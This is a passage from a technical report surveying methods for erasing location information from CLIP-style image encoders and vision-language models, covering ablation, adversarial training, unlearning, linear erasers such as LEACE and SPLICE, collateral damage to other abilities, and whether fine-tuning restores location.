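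A probe might well still recover location after a head is ablated, because ablation removes everything that head contributes but leaves what other heads contribute along the same direction. Suppose one number in the embedding is the sum of 0.6 times the photo's longitude from one head and 0.2 times the longitude from another. Ablating the first head leaves 0.2 times the longitude, plus a constant. A new probe can still predict longitude with an R² of 1 by using a larger weight. LEACE would remove the whole number, including both heads' contributions.

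The ablation also removed only what the heads add directly to the summary token. Their outputs still reached the later layers, and the patch tokens stayed the same, so a VLM that uses patch tokens would not be affected. An operator could instead ablate the heads while the encoder runs, which would change the input to the later layers. Those layers might then rebuild the missing information, as the galaxy model did after LEACE.

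Testing this would take little computation. One would ablate the heads labelled as geographic, train new location probes, and compare their scores with those of probes trained after ablating the same number of random heads.

### Removing a cue or removing an association

Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Debiasing CLIP* that labelling heads by hand takes a lot of work and often gives no clear answer. Their method finds the heads automatically by comparing CLIP's mistakes with its correct answers. It uses photos where the bird and the background conflict, and records which head most influences the choice between the two classes. A head that is the most influential in, say, 40% of the mistakes but only 10% of the correct answers is probably responding to the background, so the method would ablate it. Heads with the opposite pattern are probably responding to the bird, and the method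 strengthens their output using written descriptions of the two kinds of bird.

The researchers report a gain of more than 50% in worst-group accuracy over earlier methods that need no training. They also found that CLIP represents the association between bird and background separately from the bird and the background themselves.

This distinction matters for geography because the two reasons for erasing it call for different edits. An animal classifier that fails in America may only need to lose the association between a type of landscape and an African species. Its encoder could still record the continent without harm. Removing that association would not protect privacy, because a probe could predict the continent as well as before.

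Yeo and colleagues' method also finds only the heads that mislead CLIP on a particular task. It would miss a head that responds to Seoul but doesn't affect bird labels, so someone who wanted to hide location would have to search for heads another way, most obviously by measuring how well a probe can predict location from each head's output.

Individual neurons are a smaller target than heads. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Gabriel Goh and colleagues (2021) found neurons in CLIP that respond to the same subject in different forms, such as a photo and a written name. Some respond to geographic regions. Silencing one of these would probably remove cultural information along with location, as with the Brazil feature that Stevens and colleagues found. Other neurons could also still encode the region.

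### Training against a location classifier

Adversarial training changes the encoder's weights instead of silencing parts of it. A classifier learns to predict the country from the embedding, while the encoder learns to make the classifier fail and still do its ordinary work. The encoder minimises

L_captions − λ L_country

where L_captions is the usual loss for matching images with captions, L_country is the classifier's loss, and λ sets how much weight hiding the country gets. The classifier minimises L_country at the same time. RLACE, one of the linear erasers, works in the same way, but it trains only a projection and leaves the encoder frozen.

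The goal is more ambitious than LEACE's. With 211 equally common countries, a classifier that always gives every country the same probability has a loss of ln 211, or about 5.35. If no classifier, linear or nonlinear, could get below 5.35, the embedding would contain no information about the country. But training can only use one particular classifier, and when its loss reaches 5.35, the information may be gone or the classifier may just have failed to detect it.

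Suppose one number in the embedding is +1 for photos from Brazil and −1 for photos from Portugal, and the classifier has learned that positive means Brazil. If the encoder swaps the signs, the classifier will be wrong every time, even though a new classifier trained on the changed embeddings would be right every time. In practice, the old classifier would keep training and soon adjust to the swap. The problem lasts longer if the encoder moves the information into a pattern that the classifier is too simple to detect.

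In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained text models to hide the demographic traits of writers from a classifier. That classifier fell to chance, but a new one trained on the finished embeddings predicted the traits substantially better. The training classifier's loss is therefore not evidence of erasure. Because the study covers only text and a few broad traits, it can't be used to estimate how much country information would remain in a vision encoder.

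CLIP would pose a further difficulty because many captions name a place, so encoding the location lowers L_captions but raises the other term in the loss. With a small λ, the encoder would probably keep much of the location information, and with a large λ, it would get worse at matching images to captions. As with LEACE, using country labels would also leave differences within a country untouched.

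### What unlearning asks for

Unlearning fine-tunes a trained model on two sets of examples, a forget set with what it should lose and a retain set with what it should keep. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the general objective as

L = L_retain + λ L_forget

The simplest forget loss is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training and makes the original answer less likely. It has no natural stopping point, because the logarithm of a probability can fall without limit, and the model may deteriorate as training continues. One remedy is to penalise the model for departing from its original outputs on the retain set.

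Another method is negative preference optimisation (NPO), which pushes less hard as forgetting proceeds. The strength of the push is 2r^β/(1 + r^β), where r is the answer's current probability divided by its original probability and β controls how quickly the push fades. With β = 1, the strength falls from 1 at the start to 0.18 once the answer is a tenth as likely as before, whereas under gradient ascent it stays at 1.

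These losses assume a model that gives answers, while CLIP only compares images with text. *Unlearning the Noisy Correspondence Makes CLIP More Robust* (2025) describes an equivalent method that trains CLIP to match the unwanted photos with random or handwritten captions instead of the original ones. It also warns that if the training doesn't specify what should replace the old knowledge, CLIP may learn meaningless patterns that damage the rest of its embedding.

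### Why location is hard to specify

To make a model forget a person or an image class, one puts photos of that person or class in the forget set and other photos in the retain set. This split doesn't work for location, because nearly every outdoor photo contains some clue to where it was taken. Almost every photo would have to be in both sets, since the encoder should still represent the rest of the photo's content.

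Making an encoder forget one country at a time isn't a useful way to remove location, because an encoder that had forgotten every country this way would have forgotten all its training photos. Even forgetting only Brazil could backfire. If the encoder then represented Brazilian photos unusually badly, a probe might learn to recognise them by their poor representations.

*Partition-Aware Unlearning*, which aims to stop models from inferring an object from its usual background, has the same problem on a smaller scale. One version sorts images by whether they contain the object and whether they contain the background cue. Images with only the object go into the retain set, and images with only the cue go into the forget set. It excludes images with both from training, because the evidence for the object is mixed up with the cue. A typical street photo would belong in this last group, since its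 architecture, signs and trees are both its content and the clues to its location.

Some methods for VLMs put the same photo in both the forget and retain sets and distinguish the two by the question asked. *SIEVE* (Goh, Cap and colleagues, 2026) trained a VLM to forget some facts about a person, such as birthplace and salary, and keep others, such as hobbies and pets. *Cross-Modal Attention Guided Unlearning in Vision-Language Models* (Bhaila, Komanduri and colleagues, 2025) did the same for health and criminal records. This works because the question indicates which kind of information the user wants. A CLIP-style image encoder receives no question, so it gives the same embedding to a program that sorts animals and to one that looks for the photographer's house.

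One could try to use captions to train CLIP to forget location. The forget set would pair each photo with "a photo taken in" followed by a random country, and the retain set would pair it with a description of its contents. If the training succeeded completely, each photo would be equally similar to all 211 country sentences, and CLIP could no longer identify the country by comparing the photo with those sentences.

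A probe might still be able to recover the country. Making an image embedding equally similar to 211 sentences imposes at most 210 linear constraints on it, so a 768-dimensional embedding has at least 558 dimensions left that could encode the country. Hiding location from probes would require including a probe in the forget loss, which brings back adversarial training and its weaknesses.

### Methods that change the encoder

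Several recent methods change CLIP's weights. *ICED* (2026) fine-tunes CLIP for five epochs (passes through the training data) to make it forget image classes, using a subset of ImageNet and a second dataset of small pictures. *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* (2025) removes narrower groups of images in three stages, called forgetting, reminding and restoring.

*ICED* measures forgetting by whether CLIP still matches photos of the target classes with the right class names. This is a reasonable test if people will use CLIP for such matching. But it has the same weakness as the test with country sentences, because the image vectors may still differ between classes in ways that comparing them with names doesn't detect.

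It also matters which half of CLIP a method changes. *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* mentions an earlier method by Kravets and Namboodiri that fine-tunes only the text encoder. Using such a method to make CLIP forget the word "Brazil" would leave the image embeddings unchanged, so a location probe would score the same as before.

The most relevant method for VLMs is HFRU (Jia et al., 2026). *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes two versions, both changing only the vision encoder. One trains the encoder on incorrectly labelled photos of the unwanted object. The other uses reinforcement learning to penalise answers that contain any word on a list. For questions such as whether a certain object is in the image, changing only the vision encoder tends to work better than fine-tuning the whole VLM.

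The list of words could in principle consist of countries and cities, which would avoid the need for a separate forget set of photos. But because the penalty applies to what the VLM writes, the encoder might learn to send a signal that keeps the language model from naming the country, while its tokens still encode the location. Detecting this would require a probe on those tokens.

### Methods that leave the encoder alone

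Other researchers avoid changing the vision encoder. In *Where Identity Lives*, Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of a VLM where erasing facts about particular people would do the least harm. They asked LLaVA-1.5 two kinds of question about the same face. One required knowledge of the person, such as where they live, and the other required only the image, such as their hair colour. For each weight in the model, they measured how strongly a small change would affect each kind of answer. They then calculated how much the two patterns of sensitivity overlap in each part of the model.

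The overlap was highest in the vision encoder and in the connection to the language model. It was lowest in the small neural networks inside the language model, so the researchers changed only those networks. In a VLM based on Qwen2.5-VL, accuracy on questions about the people to be forgotten fell from 84% to 36%, and accuracy on questions about other people fell from 83.4% to 74.9%.

Ko and colleagues' reasoning suggests that removing location from the encoder could do even more damage than removing identity. A person's address isn't visible in their face, so the model has to store it, and the researchers found most of it in the language model. The clues to a photo's location, such as plants, roads and lettering, are visible, and the encoder also needs them for other tasks. The researchers did not measure this overlap for location, so this is only a plausible extension of their result.

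The people in these experiments were also easier to remove than geography in one respect. The researchers first fine-tuned the VLM on invented profiles and then removed some of them. CLIP learned geography from hundreds of millions of images, so reversing a short round of fine-tuning would not remove it.

The table shows where the various methods act. For *Partition-Aware Unlearning*, it covers the experiments on VLMs. That work also includes tests on CLIP.

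| Source | What changes | What the method removes |
|---|---|---|
| Gandelsman and colleagues | What chosen heads add to CLIP's summary token | Background cues |
| *ICED* | CLIP's weights | Image classes |
| *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* | CLIP's weights | Groups of images |
| HFRU, in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* | The VLM's vision encoder | Objects |
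| *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* | The connection to the language model, and adapters inside it | Links between objects and backgrounds |
| Ko and colleagues | Neural networks inside the language model | Facts about people |
| Goh and colleagues | Attention inside the language model | Facts about people |
| Bhaila and colleagues | Added modules that alter some image tokens | Health and criminal records |

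The last four methods leave the encoder's output unchanged, so anyone who can read that output could still train a location probe on it. Goh and colleagues' list of facts to forget includes a person's current residence, but the VLM had learned to associate that residence with the person's face. Forgetting it wouldn't stop the VLM from recognising a street in the background.

### Does the embedding have a separate geographic part?

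Unlearning would be much easier if the embedding were the sum of a geographic part and a part for everything else. *GeoShield* assumes such a split. It asks a VLM to describe a photo without mentioning places, landmarks or other geographic clues, and CLIP's text network turns the description into a vector. This vector stands for the non-geographic part, and the geographic part is whatever remains after subtracting it from the image vector:

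geographic part ≈ image vector − vector of the place-free description

*GeoShield* then searches for faint noise that makes the photo's embedding less similar to the geographic part and more similar to the description. It also targets individual regions of the photo, such as a recognisable tower.

The protection works well against some models. GPT-4o located 41.6% of 1,602 street views to within 200 km without the protection, but only 7.6% with it. The protection was much less effective against Gemini 2.5, whose share fell only from 47.6% to 32.4%. The split contributes to the effect, as GPT-4o's average error was 7,564 km with it and 4,481 km without it.

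However, the noise can be effective without a clean split. The subtraction leaves everything the description omits, such as the camera angle, the exact colours and the number of parked cars. The description may also reveal the location indirectly, for example by mentioning palm trees. The paper calls the features entangled and its split an approximation.

This approximation can be rough. Suppose the image vector and the description vector both have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.3, which is plausible for a photo and a matching caption in CLIP. The squared length of their difference is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 1.4, so the "geographic part" has a length of about 1.18, which is longer than the embedding it is supposed to be part of. Most of it must be something other than location, including the general difference between how CLIP represents images and text.

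The noise also changed information other than location. LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of the photos before and after protection had a BLEU similarity score of 0.25, where 1 means identical wording. Three methods that protected location much less scored between 0.45 and 0.50. A rival method that only pushes the photo's embedding away from its original value also increased GPT-4o's errors, though by less than *GeoShield* did. Any large change to the embedding is therefore likely to remove some location information.

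Probes could test the split directly. If the split is complete, a location probe trained on the description vectors should score about 0, and a probe for ordinary objects trained on the geographic parts should also fail. *GeoShield* measured only how the noise affected VLMs' guesses and descriptions, so its results don't show whether an encoder could lose its geographic information and keep the rest.

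### Training without place names

The most drastic option is to train a new encoder on captions without place names. Suppose a batch contains a beach photo from Brazil and another from Cornwall, both captioned "beach". The text network gives both captions the same vector, so the model can do no better than assign each photo a probability of one half for each caption. Encoding the vegetation or the light can't improve on this, which removes one of the training pressures to encode where a beach is.

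Editing captions would be better than deleting them. Deleting every caption with a location would remove most of the hotel captions in Basu and colleagues' sample from Re-LAION2B-en, but few of the living-room captions. The new encoder would then learn less about hotels for reasons unrelated to privacy.

An encoder trained on edited captions would still learn some geography from ordinary words such as "sari". In a multilingual dataset, the language of the caption is also a clue, because recognising what Brazil and Portugal look like helps an encoder match photos with Portuguese text. Photos also contain shop signs and number plates, and an encoder that learns to read them will pick up place names that no caption filter can remove.

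The evidence on this is indirect. Vision-only encoders learn some geography without captions, so removing only the place names from the captions is unlikely to bring a probe's score to 0.

Training an encoder from scratch is expensive, so an operator might prefer to fine-tune an existing one on the edited captions. Fine-tuning would remove the reward for encoding location without adding a penalty, so the encoder could keep what it had already learned about location. Adding a location classifier to the training would provide that penalty, and the edited captions would remove much of the conflict between the classifier and the caption loss.

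## What else is lost when location is removed?

An encoder infers location from architecture, vegetation, script, road markings, climate and dress, and the same features help it recognise buildings, plants and text. Erasing location is therefore likely to remove some other useful information, but how much is mostly unknown. For geography, the experiment that comes closest to measuring this loss swapped location information between photos instead of erasing it. The most careful measurements after linear erasure come from work on text.

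### Real differences and skewed samples

A feature can covary with country because countries differ in that feature, or only because of how someone collected the photos. For example, if the Japanese photos in a sample show food unusually often, LEACE will make food harder to detect from the embedding, simply because of what the photographers chose to photograph.

A sample in which every country contributes the same mix of subjects prevents this. Whether a photo shows food then has no covariance with the country labels, so LEACE does not need to remove it. The Flickr photos that Locatelli and colleagues used come fairly close to this at a coarse level, because all 40 subject groups have roughly the same imbalance between countries. But within a group such as food, the dishes still differ by country.

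Balancing the data can reduce the damage from a skewed sample without weakening the erasure, but it can't do the same for real differences between countries. For example, curved tiled roofs are more common in Japan than in Norway in any representative set of photos. One could give extra weight to the few Norwegian photos with such roofs until both countries had the same share. LEACE would then preserve the information about roofs, but in ordinary photos that information would still reveal the country. This weaker erasure may be acceptable for an animal classifier, but not for privacy, which requires removing such clues.

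In the extreme case, the country fully determines a property, so erasing the country from a linear model's view erases the property too. One example is whether a photo comes from a country that drives on the left. Once every country has the same average embedding, the left-driving and right-driving groups also share that average, so no linear model can predict the driving side better than a constant guess.

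Most tasks depend only partly on location. Wild jaguars live in the Americas and wild leopards in Africa and Asia, so a classifier can tell them apart partly by their surroundings. Its accuracy may fall after erasure because it has lost this shortcut, even if the embedding captures the animals' coats as well as before. Telling jaguars from pumas in Brazil is a better test of what the embedding still captures about the animal, because knowing the country doesn't help.

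### Moving landmarks by swapping dimensions

Locatelli and colleagues tried to change a landmark's location inside Qwen2.5-VL-3B while leaving the rest of the model's description intact. They took the vector representing the last input token after the first layer and ranked its dimensions by their weight in a location probe. They overwrote the top-ranked dimensions for a source photo with the values from a target photo and let the model describe the result. For example, an ideal edit would produce a description of the Eiffel Tower in Cologne.

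The test used 51 famous landmarks, each paired with five targets in other countries. Dropping places that the model could not locate correctly left 208 pairs. The researchers counted how often the output contained the target's country, city or region, how often it kept the source landmark's name, and how often it did both. As a control, they swapped the same number of randomly chosen dimensions. Each table cell gives the result for the ranked dimensions, then for the random ones.

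| Dimensions swapped | Target location appears | Landmark name kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1% / 0% | 73% / 76% | 1% / 0% |
| 50% | 12% / 2% | 33% / 41% | 2% / 1% |
| 60% | 78% / 41% | 12% / 20% | 11% / 6% |
| 70% | 93% / 83% | 5% / 10% | 4% / 7% |
| 100% | 97% / 97% | 3% / 3% | 3% / 3% |

The best result was 11%, or about 23 of the 208 pairs, compared with about 12 for random dimensions. At that setting the location changed in most outputs, but the landmark's name usually disappeared too. The model had mostly switched to describing the target photo, as it did when the researchers replaced the whole vector. With 70% of the dimensions swapped, random dimensions did slightly better than the chosen ones.

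In the control, swapping a random half of the dimensions removed the name from 59% of the outputs, while swapping the half most useful for location removed it from 67%. Most of the loss therefore came from overwriting so much of the vector, and only about eight percentage points came from the choice of dimensions.

The researchers call their figures a lower bound because they counted only exact string matches. After one swap, the model described the Taj Mahal as the "Taji Palace, Rome, Italy". The location changed and the building is still partly recognisable, but the output counts as a failure because the name doesn't match. Typos and stray characters also prevent a match.

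Exact matching can also overcount successes. One output named Cologne Cathedral, added that it was also known as Notre-Dame de Paris, and placed it in France. It counts as a match because it contains both the old name and the new location, but it confuses two cathedrals. The 11% is therefore a lower bound on how often the edit worked at least partly, and the rate of clean edits could be lower.

An eraser might do much less damage than these swaps did. A swap inserts another place's values, along with everything else the target photo stores in the same dimensions, while LEACE only removes information. The best swap replaced about 1,230 of 2,048 dimensions, whereas LEACE with country labels removes at most 210 directions. The test is also unusually harsh, because a language model that has learned that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris is likely to change the name and the location together. Still,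 the experiment does not support the idea that one can remove location by changing a few dimensions and leave the landmark intact.

### Erasing source and language from documents

In text, linear erasure has sometimes made embeddings more useful. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) used LEACE to remove a document's source or language from the embeddings of ten text models. Their most striking results come from summaries of Swiss court decisions in German, French and Italian. Before erasure, the main axis of variation in the German and French embeddings separated the two languages almost exactly, so a German and a French summary of the same decision could be far apart.

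The researchers took a summary in one language and searched for its counterpart in another. With E5-large, a multilingual model, the counterpart came first in 17.5% of German–Italian searches before erasure and 82.6% afterwards. Erasing the source also helped to group American congressional bills and newspaper articles by topic. With the GIST-small model, cluster purity, the share of documents that belong to their cluster's main topic, rose from 38.0% to 54.9%.

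Photo search could benefit in the same way. Someone looking for playgrounds of a certain design may get results mostly from one country, because the embeddings also match on the trees and the light. Removing country information from the embeddings might bring up similar playgrounds in other countries.

Fan and colleagues also checked whether the erasers did harm outside their intended task. They fitted one eraser on the distinction between bills and newspaper articles, and another on the distinction between two publishers' summaries of US Supreme Court cases. Applying both to two models' embeddings of unrelated texts hardly changed scores in legal searches, news searches and eight tests of sentence similarity. Removing the main axes of variation instead of using LEACE lowered scores on such benchmarks considerably, so the tests can detect damage.

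These checks are encouraging, but they covered an easy case. Each eraser had only two labels and so removed a single direction, while erasing 211 countries can require removing 210. In the Swiss data, the summaries in each language also covered the same kinds of decision, so language had little to do with content. Photos have no equivalent of these translations, because the same scene can't be photographed in two countries. Fan and colleagues' derivation assumes that content and the erased attribute are uncorrelated, and they warn that LEACE may distort similarities when the two are correlated.

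Some of their results suggest that erasing country information may not always improve search. For English news articles from dozens of outlets, many with only a handful of articles, erasing the outlet did not improve the search. The researchers suggest merging outlets into broader categories, which for photos would mean using regions instead of countries. The gains were larger where a single direction accounted for much of the variation in the embeddings (a correlation of 0.79). In a general photo collection, that direction probably reflects the subject more than the country, so erasing geography could improve search much less.

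### Protecting a chosen task

An operator who knows which task matters can try to protect it during erasure. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* introduces SPLICE, an eraser designed for this. Like LEACE, SPLICE reduces the embedding's covariance with the concept to 0. It also preserves the embedding's exact covariance with a chosen task label, and makes the smallest change that satisfies both conditions.

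Suppose an embedding of animal photos has two uncorrelated numbers, x₁ for the dryness of the landscape and x₂ for stripes on the animal, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Only dryness covaries with the continent. The standardised label for "zebra" has a covariance of 0.3 with dryness and 0.6 with stripes. The two erasers then give

LEACE: (x₁, x₂) → (0, x₂)

SPLICE: (x₁, x₂) → (0.5x₂, x₂)

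LEACE reduces the first number's covariance with "zebra" from 0.3 to 0. SPLICE leaves it at 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the first number's covariance with the continent is 0 because stripes are unrelated to the continent.

However, SPLICE doesn't preserve any information about the landscape; it replaces it with a weaker copy of the stripe signal. In either case, a new linear model can learn only from x₂, so its R² for "zebra" falls from 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45 before the edit to 0.6² = 0.36 after it.

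SPLICE can still help when a classifier is retrained with a penalty on large weights, or when the program that uses the embeddings is unchanged. The researchers tested it by removing gender from embeddings of biographies while trying to preserve whether the person was a professor. In their most skewed training set, where 90% of the men and 10% of the women were professors, LEACE kept 7% of the task covariance, measured by its squared length, while SPLICE kept all of it by design. On test biographies with no link between gender and profession, a classifier retrained with the penalty was more accurate after SPLICE than after LEACE.

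On the full collection, which has 28 professions and a weaker link to gender, erasure did little damage. Without retraining, either method lowered accuracy from 81.3% to 81.1%. For geography, this suggests that the damage from removing one direction may grow from slight to serious as a task's link to place gets stronger.

Keeping the covariance can also exaggerate the protected information, as the extra copy of the stripes does. In the language model Llama 2 7B, the researchers removed stereotypes about professions while protecting factual gender, such as the fact that a waitress is a woman. A one-unit rise in a profession's factual score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 15.7 before the edit, by 12.1 after LEACE and by 24.3 after SPLICE. Similarly, when they erased smiling from the raw pixels of face photos while protecting glasses, SPLICE darkened the area around the eyes of people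 who wore glasses and lightened it for many who didn't.

SPLICE has no solution when a task's covariance lies entirely within the directions that the erasure must remove, as it does for predicting which side of the road a country drives on. With many labels, the directions to protect and the directions to erase also inevitably overlap. Protecting 600 species can require 599 directions and erasing 211 countries can require 210, for a total of 809, but CLIP-large's embedding has only 768 dimensions.

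Using SPLICE at several layers is risky too. On a test of whether Llama 2 7B links pronouns to the right profession, SPLICE's results got worse as the researchers applied it to more layers, possibly because they were protecting 40 professions at once. SPLICE also protects only the tasks on its list. In the zebra example, its mean squared change is 1.25, compared with 1 for LEACE, so it could harm an unlisted task more than LEACE would.

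### When knowing the place helps

Removing place information can improve recognition when place is a misleading cue. Ablating CLIP's place-related heads made the model better at naming birds shown against backgrounds that don't match their habitat. A camera-trap classifier that works in Africa but fails in America might improve too.

There is also good evidence for giving the model location information instead of removing it. *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts* uses a small network to turn a photo's coordinates into a vector, which the classifier combines with the image features. The paper compares this with training on images alone and with IRM and CORAL, two methods that push a model towards features that behave alike in every group. Each cell in the table gives the average score, then the worst-group score. The last column uses the version with the best worst-group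 score for each task.

| Task and groups | Image only | IRM | CORAL | With coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land use in satellite images, by continent | 67.1% / 47.6% | 64.7% / 48.4% | 65.3% / 49.4% | 66.6% / 55.8% |
| Wealth from satellite images, urban and rural (correlation) | 0.78 / 0.45 | 0.77 / 0.41 | 0.76 / 0.39 | 0.82 / 0.57 |
| Species in outdoor photos, by biome | 58.8% / 53.1% | – | – | 73.6% / 71.1% |
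| Content of US Flickr photos, urban and rural | 50.7% / 48.1% | – | – | 52.4% / 49.2% |

IRM and CORAL are the closest methods in the table to erasure. For land use, they raised accuracy on the worst continent by 0.8 and 1.8 percentage points, but the standard errors are around one point, so the gains may be due to chance. Average accuracy fell by about two points. For wealth, both methods lowered the worst group's score. This is only indirect evidence against erasure, because neither method guarantees that a probe will fail to recover location, and the wealth groups were urban and rural areas instead of countries.

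Coordinates help most with identifying species. The dataset has 8,142 species, and knowing that a photo comes from Madagascar rules out the great majority of them. Coordinates help little with the Flickr photos, which all come from one country and show more general subjects. How the coordinates are combined with the image also matters. One version used the coordinates to rescale the image features, and its average accuracy on species was 53.1%, lower than with images alone.

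The gain of about 15 points for species probably overstates the loss from erasure, because the classifier received exact coordinates, while a small probe could recover only the rough location of landmarks from CLIP's embedding. For photos with GPS tags, the operator could also avoid part of the loss by erasing location from the shared embeddings and passing the coordinates separately to a species classifier that has permission to use them. This would restore the information that a photo comes from Madagascar, but not any detail of a leaf that the eraser had removed along with it.

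### A test battery for collateral damage

Research on image generators suggests that erasing a concept can damage similar concepts, so these are worth checking when location is removed. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, used five methods to erase concepts such as "cat" from Stable Diffusion and then prompted it for similar things, such as tigers. CLIP recognised the requested object in 85.0% of the pictures of similar objects before erasure and in 64.3% to 82.7% afterwards, depending on the method. The method that did the least damage also erased the least. CLIP still recognised the erased object in 41.8% of the pictures meant to show it, compared with 8.1% for the most thorough method.

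These methods work on generators, so their numbers don't carry over to an image encoder, but the test design does. Amara and colleagues tested synonyms and lookalikes of the erased concept, and things that usually appear with it, because a general quality score could miss damage confined to them. The concepts most closely related to a country are its buildings, scripts, landmarks, dishes and wildlife. The table proposes two tests for each ability, one where knowing the place is enough to answer and one where it isn't.

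| Ability | Place is a clue | Place is no help | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building style | Japanese or Norwegian wooden buildings | Baroque or modern buildings in Prague | High |
| Landmark names | Famous towers worldwide | Churches in Rome | High |
| Script reading | Is the sign in Thai or Georgian? | Which of ten Thai words is on the sign? | Medium to high |
| Species | Jaguar or leopard | Jaguar or puma in Brazil | Medium |
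| Food | Polish or Japanese dumplings | Soup or salad in Japan | Medium |
| Generic objects | Household stoves from different countries | Mug or bowl in one country | Low |

The losses in the last column are guesses based mainly on CLIP-large's probe scores, which were high for landmarks, moderate for prominent text and food, and low for objects. None was measured by erasing geographic information. For species, the gain from coordinates suggests that place matters more than the low probe score for flowers implies. The loss should be greater where place is a clue, because erasure removes that clue as well as any visual detail encoded in the same directions.

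The guess for generic objects is the least certain. Location is hard to predict from photos of mugs or bowls, but LEACE removes the same directions from every photo's representation. If some of these directions also separate mugs from bowls, the test will show damage.

Each test also needs the comparison with random erasure of equal rank. For example, accuracy on dumplings might be 80% with the original embedding, 71% after LEACE, and 78% on average after ten random erasures. Two points of the nine-point drop would then be expected from losing that many directions, and the other seven would come from the particular directions LEACE removed. The spread of the ten random results indicates whether the seven-point difference is more than noise.

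The evaluator should score each ability with and without retraining. Without retraining, one can compare the edited embeddings with CLIP's text vectors for "jaguar" and "puma". With retraining, one fits a new linear classifier to the edited embeddings. If only the score without retraining drops, the information is still linearly readable, but existing programs can no longer use it well, which SPLICE or a new classifier might fix. If both scores drop, the linear signal has weakened, and no linear eraser that removes the same directions will restore it.

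The evaluator should also report every score separately by region, because the average can stay stable when a gain in Europe offsets a loss in Africa. It is hard to predict which regions would lose most. Erasure could help a classifier that misidentifies objects because their surroundings are unfamiliar, but it could also hurt one that relies on information about the region to recognise an unfamiliar-looking stove. Countries with few photos in the fitting sample are at particular risk, because LEACE may remove accidental features of those photos along with real signs of the country.

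## Does fine-tuning bring location back?

Further training would probably make location readable again in most erased encoders. Fine-tuning an ordinary CLIP encoder to tell Los Angeles districts apart raised its accuracy from 39% to 82%, and a dozen photos were enough to reverse some methods of unlearning faces. But nobody seems to have fine-tuned an encoder after erasing location from it, so it is unclear whether training would uncover information that the erasure left behind or teach the encoder geography again.

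### Where the erasure sits

How much further training is needed to bring location back depends on how the operator built the erasure. If LEACE runs as a separate step, someone who holds the weights can delete it without any training. Learned prompts, which are extra input vectors trained to change a model's behaviour, are just as easy to delete. *Approximate Domain Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses them to make CLIP forget a chosen type of image, such as illustrations, while CLIP's own weights stay frozen. Updating the weights as well made CLIP lose many of its other abilities, so the prompt-only version did less damage, though it is easier to undo.

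A user who can only fine-tune the model through an API can't delete the eraser. But if fine-tuning updates the encoder, the encoder can learn to represent location in directions the eraser doesn't remove.

An operator can also merge the eraser into the encoder's weights. CLIP's last layer multiplies the summary token h by a matrix V to get the embedding x = Vh. LEACE then computes x − M(x − μ), where M stands for the product W⁺PW. Substituting Vh for x gives

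(I − M)Vh + Mμ

where I is the identity matrix. This is a single matrix and a constant, so the operator can store them in place of V and there is no separate step to delete. The vector h still contains location, though. Someone with the weights can train a probe on h without changing the encoder at all. Merging the eraser into an earlier layer would avoid this, but later layers may then rebuild the signal even without training.

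Fine-tuning an encoder with a merged eraser can stall at first. Suppose the tester adds a linear layer that predicts longitude, starts it from the best probe for the erased embedding, and trains it together with the encoder to minimise squared error. That probe's weights are 0, so the average update to the encoder, which is proportional to them, is also 0. The average update to the probe is 0 too, because the embedding has no covariance with longitude. A tester who stopped early could mistake this stall for robust erasure. Random differences between batches would eventually end the stall, and starting from random weights avoids it.

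An unlearned encoder has no eraser to delete, and its earlier layers may have changed too. Further training has to restore the old way of recognising places or develop a new one. A new one may be quick to learn, because an encoder that has kept its other abilities can still tell Thai script from Georgian and palms from birches, and only has to learn which countries they are found in.

### Fine-tuning encoders that nobody had erased

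*What Does CLIP Learn for Regional Geolocalization?* measures how much fine-tuning improves on a simple readout. The researchers collected 9,085 street views from eight districts of Greater Los Angeles, including Hollywood, Pasadena and Long Beach, and used 6,359 of them for training. The task was to name the district shown in each photo. LoRA, one of the methods they tried, trains small added matrices while the original weights stay frozen. The last column gives the average distance from a photo to the centre of the predicted district.

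| What the training changed | Accuracy | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (CLIP compares photos with district names) | 39.0% | 12.3 km |
| Scale and offset of the text scores | 41.5% | 12.3 km |
| Linear classifier on frozen embeddings | 38.5% | 11.2 km |
| Last block of the encoder, and a classifier | 75.9% | 5.1 km |
| LoRA matrices in the encoder, and a classifier | 78.4% | 4.2 km |
| Whole image encoder, and a classifier | 82.1% | 3.9 km |

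Training took ten passes through the photos, or about 8,000 steps. The gain from fine-tuning the whole encoder ranged from 6.7 percentage points in Venice Beach to 60.6 in Hollywood.

The linear classifier did slightly worse than comparing each embedding with eight text vectors and picking the closest. This is suspicious because that comparison is itself a linear classification, so a well-fitted linear classifier should do at least about as well. The paper warns that a low score from a frozen probe doesn't mean CLIP lacks regional information, and recommends stronger probes. Some of the gain from fine-tuning may therefore come from information that a stronger probe would have extracted from the frozen embeddings.

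The fine-tuned scores may also overstate how well the encoders would do on new places. Each point has four photos facing different directions, and the researchers split photos rather than places between training and testing. As a result, 55% of the test photos share their coordinates with a training photo and 80% are within 50 m of one. The fine-tuned encoders may partly have memorised places they saw in training. The study also covers only one city, and it used a single random seed, so it doesn't show how much the scores would vary between runs.

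Fine-tuning seems to have taught the encoder something new. When the researchers cut the test photos into 16 × 16 pixel blocks and shuffled the blocks, the fine-tuned models changed their answer for 43% to 46% of the photos, compared with 11% to 15% for the frozen models. The fine-tuned models evidently relied more on how a scene is arranged. Painting over vegetation or sky also changed more answers than painting over text or vehicles, so removing shop signs from the photos would not have undone much of the training's effect.

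A weak linear readout of location gives little protection against someone who can fine-tune the encoder on a few thousand labelled photos. This CLIP encoder still had all its original features, so one that has been through LEACE or unlearning might need more photos.

### Fine-tuning with millions of photos

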